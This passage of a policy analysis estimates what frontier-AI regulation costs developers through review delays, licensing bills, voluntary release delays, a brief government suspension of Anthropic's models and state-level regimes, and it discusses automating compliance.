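A 30-day review with a 20 percent chance of refusal and 30 days of repairs would delay release by an average of 42 days. If the new model would bring in $2 billion a year, half of it profit, that delay would cost the developer about $115 million, or 16 times the $7 million in incremental compliance costs. The loss would be smaller if the review overlapped with the developer's own tests, or if the model stayed on the market longer afterwards.

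Thirty days is a realistic length for a review. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Federal proposals have since moved closer to requiring government approval of models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three main bills, but it would still let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures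 would not start for 18 months.

A power to block models directly delays only the releases the regulator blocks, while a licensing requirement delays every release. If the regulator blocks one model in 20 for 90 days, the average delay across all models is four and a half days. But a developer can't know beforehand which models the regulator will block, so it may wait for informal approval before every release. In practice, the power would then differ little from licensing.

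None of these bills is law, but developers already face federal demands. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. A tracker of state bills wouldn't include that deadline.

### Delays that developers chose

Some developers have recently delayed models voluntarily, which gives a sense of how much time ordinary caution adds to a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited about two to six weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI's decision was voluntary, but SB 53 can make a company's own standard legally binding because it requires large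 developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future ones. Both steps are voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed making such a wait compulsory for all frontier developers, initially at 60 to 90 days.

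The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how these steps would change the pace of development. Lifland (2026) reports the group's results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

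| Step | Modeled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, other research continuing | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence: 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
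| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months | Lifland |

Six weeks without pretraining sets AI development back only two or three days, because researchers keep working and can use what they learn when training starts. A wait before using new models slows development more because it applies to every model. This effect is also smaller than it looks because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

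These are forecasts about AI systems that don't exist yet. Lifland says the group's waiting-period figures are medians of wide distributions, and thinks the pretraining delay estimate is slightly too low. Both sets of results come from the same group's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Still, the reasoning matters for any law that delays releases. A developer waiting for a license could use the finished model in its own research, unless the law also restricted internal use. Customers would get the model six weeks late, but the next model might arrive almost on time. Lost sales could slow research by leaving less money for chips, though the effect might be tiny for a developer with plenty of investors. A compulsory wait before internal use would slow research without making customers wait. Release dates are therefore a good measure of what customers lose, but not of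 how fast AI is advancing.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The largest recent interruption came from a government order. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed the directive. The firm called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

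Anthropic thought the government was concerned about a "jailbreak," a way around the safeguards that limit the model's use in hacking. The company argued that the technique revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether the government had stronger evidence.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after the interruption began on June 12. News reports describe the interruption as lasting two or three weeks.

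If Fable 5 had been earning $5 billion a year, 19 days offline would have cost about $260 million in revenue, or 37 times the yearly compliance cost in the worked example. The actual loss may have been much smaller, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. The security commitments would add to the cost.

This one order involved all three kinds of slowing. Businesses lost a model they had adopted, and Anthropic had to withdraw a product it had tested and released. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it could have interrupted research, although Anthropic didn't report how much. Foreign customers may also become warier of American models. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* argued that countries building these models into their economies will have to accept whatever Washington decides.

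Yet the order would add nothing to a count of bills or laws, or to RegData's count of restrictions, because it was a letter to one company under powers Congress had already granted. Preempting state AI laws would not have prevented it. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute. Such a law would add to the bill count but might reduce the burden if it made orders like this one rarer or easier to predict.

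### Start-ups, liability and fifty regimes

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has made a detailed case against state laws on AI development. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, start from a Supreme Court case about a California law on pork. The court noted that farmers could follow California's rules everywhere, keep separate herds, or stop selling in the state. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a small AI developer often has none of these choices, because it can't easily keep its product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers, and may have no lawyer on staff.

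Liability makes the problem worse because a developer in Seattle that never does business in New York could still be responsible under New York law if another company builds a New York service on its model. Developers of open models are the most exposed because anyone can download what they release. Even a license that forbids use in New York may not protect them, since users can easily ignore it.

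Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that such laws could make AI less safe. A small developer that has to write assessments of catastrophic risks has less time to fix the routine problems that affect many more people. It might also hold back a useful product because the law makes it assess the product's risks but not its benefits.

They wrote in September 2025 about RAISE as the legislature had passed it, the original Colorado act, and California's AB 1018. New York has since limited RAISE's heaviest duties to large developers, and Colorado has repealed the duties they objected to. Their points about start-ups are now much stronger against broad rules on automated decisions than against the frontier laws. Their point about downstream liability could still matter to a large developer of open models.

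The possibility of fifty separate state regimes is a stronger objection to approval requirements than to disclosure requirements. Suppose the 47 states without a frontier law each passed one that added $500,000 a year in filings. A large developer would pay another $23.5 million a year, which is more than three times the worked example's incremental cost but only about 0.12 percent of revenue. Now suppose ten states each required approval before release, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of taking an extra month. The chance of at least one delay would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and a developer that wanted to release a model nationwide would have to wait for the slowest state. If states moved from publishing duties to licensing, the case for a single federal process would be much stronger.

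### Few companies and similar duties

Supporters of frontier laws argue that they do not affect start-ups and impose much the same requirements on large developers everywhere. The overlap between SB 53 and RAISE supports the second point. California will also accept compliance with comparable federal standards in place of duplicate filings, according to Brookings.

The argument has support in both parties. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" that develop the most advanced models, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have added independent audits and placed more duties on larger developers.

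The laws' narrow coverage is a good answer to complaints about total cost, but a law that covers only eight developers could still delay products across the economy, because thousands of other companies use those developers' models. Small companies may also feel the laws indirectly. Brookings reports that some venture investors worry that customers and investors will come to expect the same reports and risk assessments from start-ups. Others see good governance as a sign that a company is ready to grow. If buyers trust companies that publish such reports, the laws could speed up adoption, but nobody has measured either effect yet.

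### When delay is the purpose

Some people want AI development to slow down and see delay as a benefit. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that capabilities have to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

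They disagree about how much delay is enough. Amodei opposes a pause, but Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic's 14-day wait is so short that it is hardly worth offering. For people with these views, the small delay from SB 53 is a reason to think the law is too weak.

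The main objection is that other countries might not slow down. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that a slower American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. This effect would only reduce the problem, and Lifland accepts that a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

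Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, which the September essay gives as a reason for urgency. If a month's delay cost the public $50 billion in late benefits and a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. Nobody knows whether a month would do that, and it depends on what developers and governments do with the time.

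### Letting AI do the compliance work

The cost of complying may fall as AI improves. O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for LawAI, argue that AI systems will be able to do much of the work that AI laws require, such as testing models, watching for incidents, drafting transparency reports and following changes in the law. The two say they are on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, and Frazier co-wrote the 2025 article that popularized the count of a thousand bills.

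They propose an "automatability trigger," a clause that delays a law until compliance is cheap. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking whether a model is that dangerous now takes a lot of experts' time, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met several conditions:

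- It wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of harmless models and misses no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every covered company on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily review.

A revenue threshold protects small companies by exempting them, even if their models are dangerous. The trigger would instead limit the cost for every developer, so a legislature could cover small developers too. It would also give AI companies a reason to build the test, since they would know there would be a market for it.

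If few models are dangerous, many of the models flagged by a test with a 1 percent error rate can be harmless. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, ten of which are dangerous. The test would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990, so about half of the flagged models would be harmless. People would still have to review the 20 or so flagged models, but that is far less work than reviewing all 1,000.

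The larger risk is that the trigger comes too late, because dangerous capabilities could arrive before there is a reliable test for them. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this and also warn that someone could misuse the test to train a model to engineer pathogens better. Legislators who worry more about acting too late than too early should be wary of such a trigger.

For a large developer, automation would mostly reduce a cost that is already small. If AI did 80 percent of the additional staff work in the worked example, the incremental cost would fall from $7 million to $3 million, a saving of 0.02 percent of revenue. Some costs would remain because people would still have to guard data centers and do the kinds of testing that depend on human judgment. AI could shorten an approval process if regulators also used it to review applications, but it could not shorten a waiting period written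 into the law. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that developers wait six months before distributing the weights of their most advanced models.
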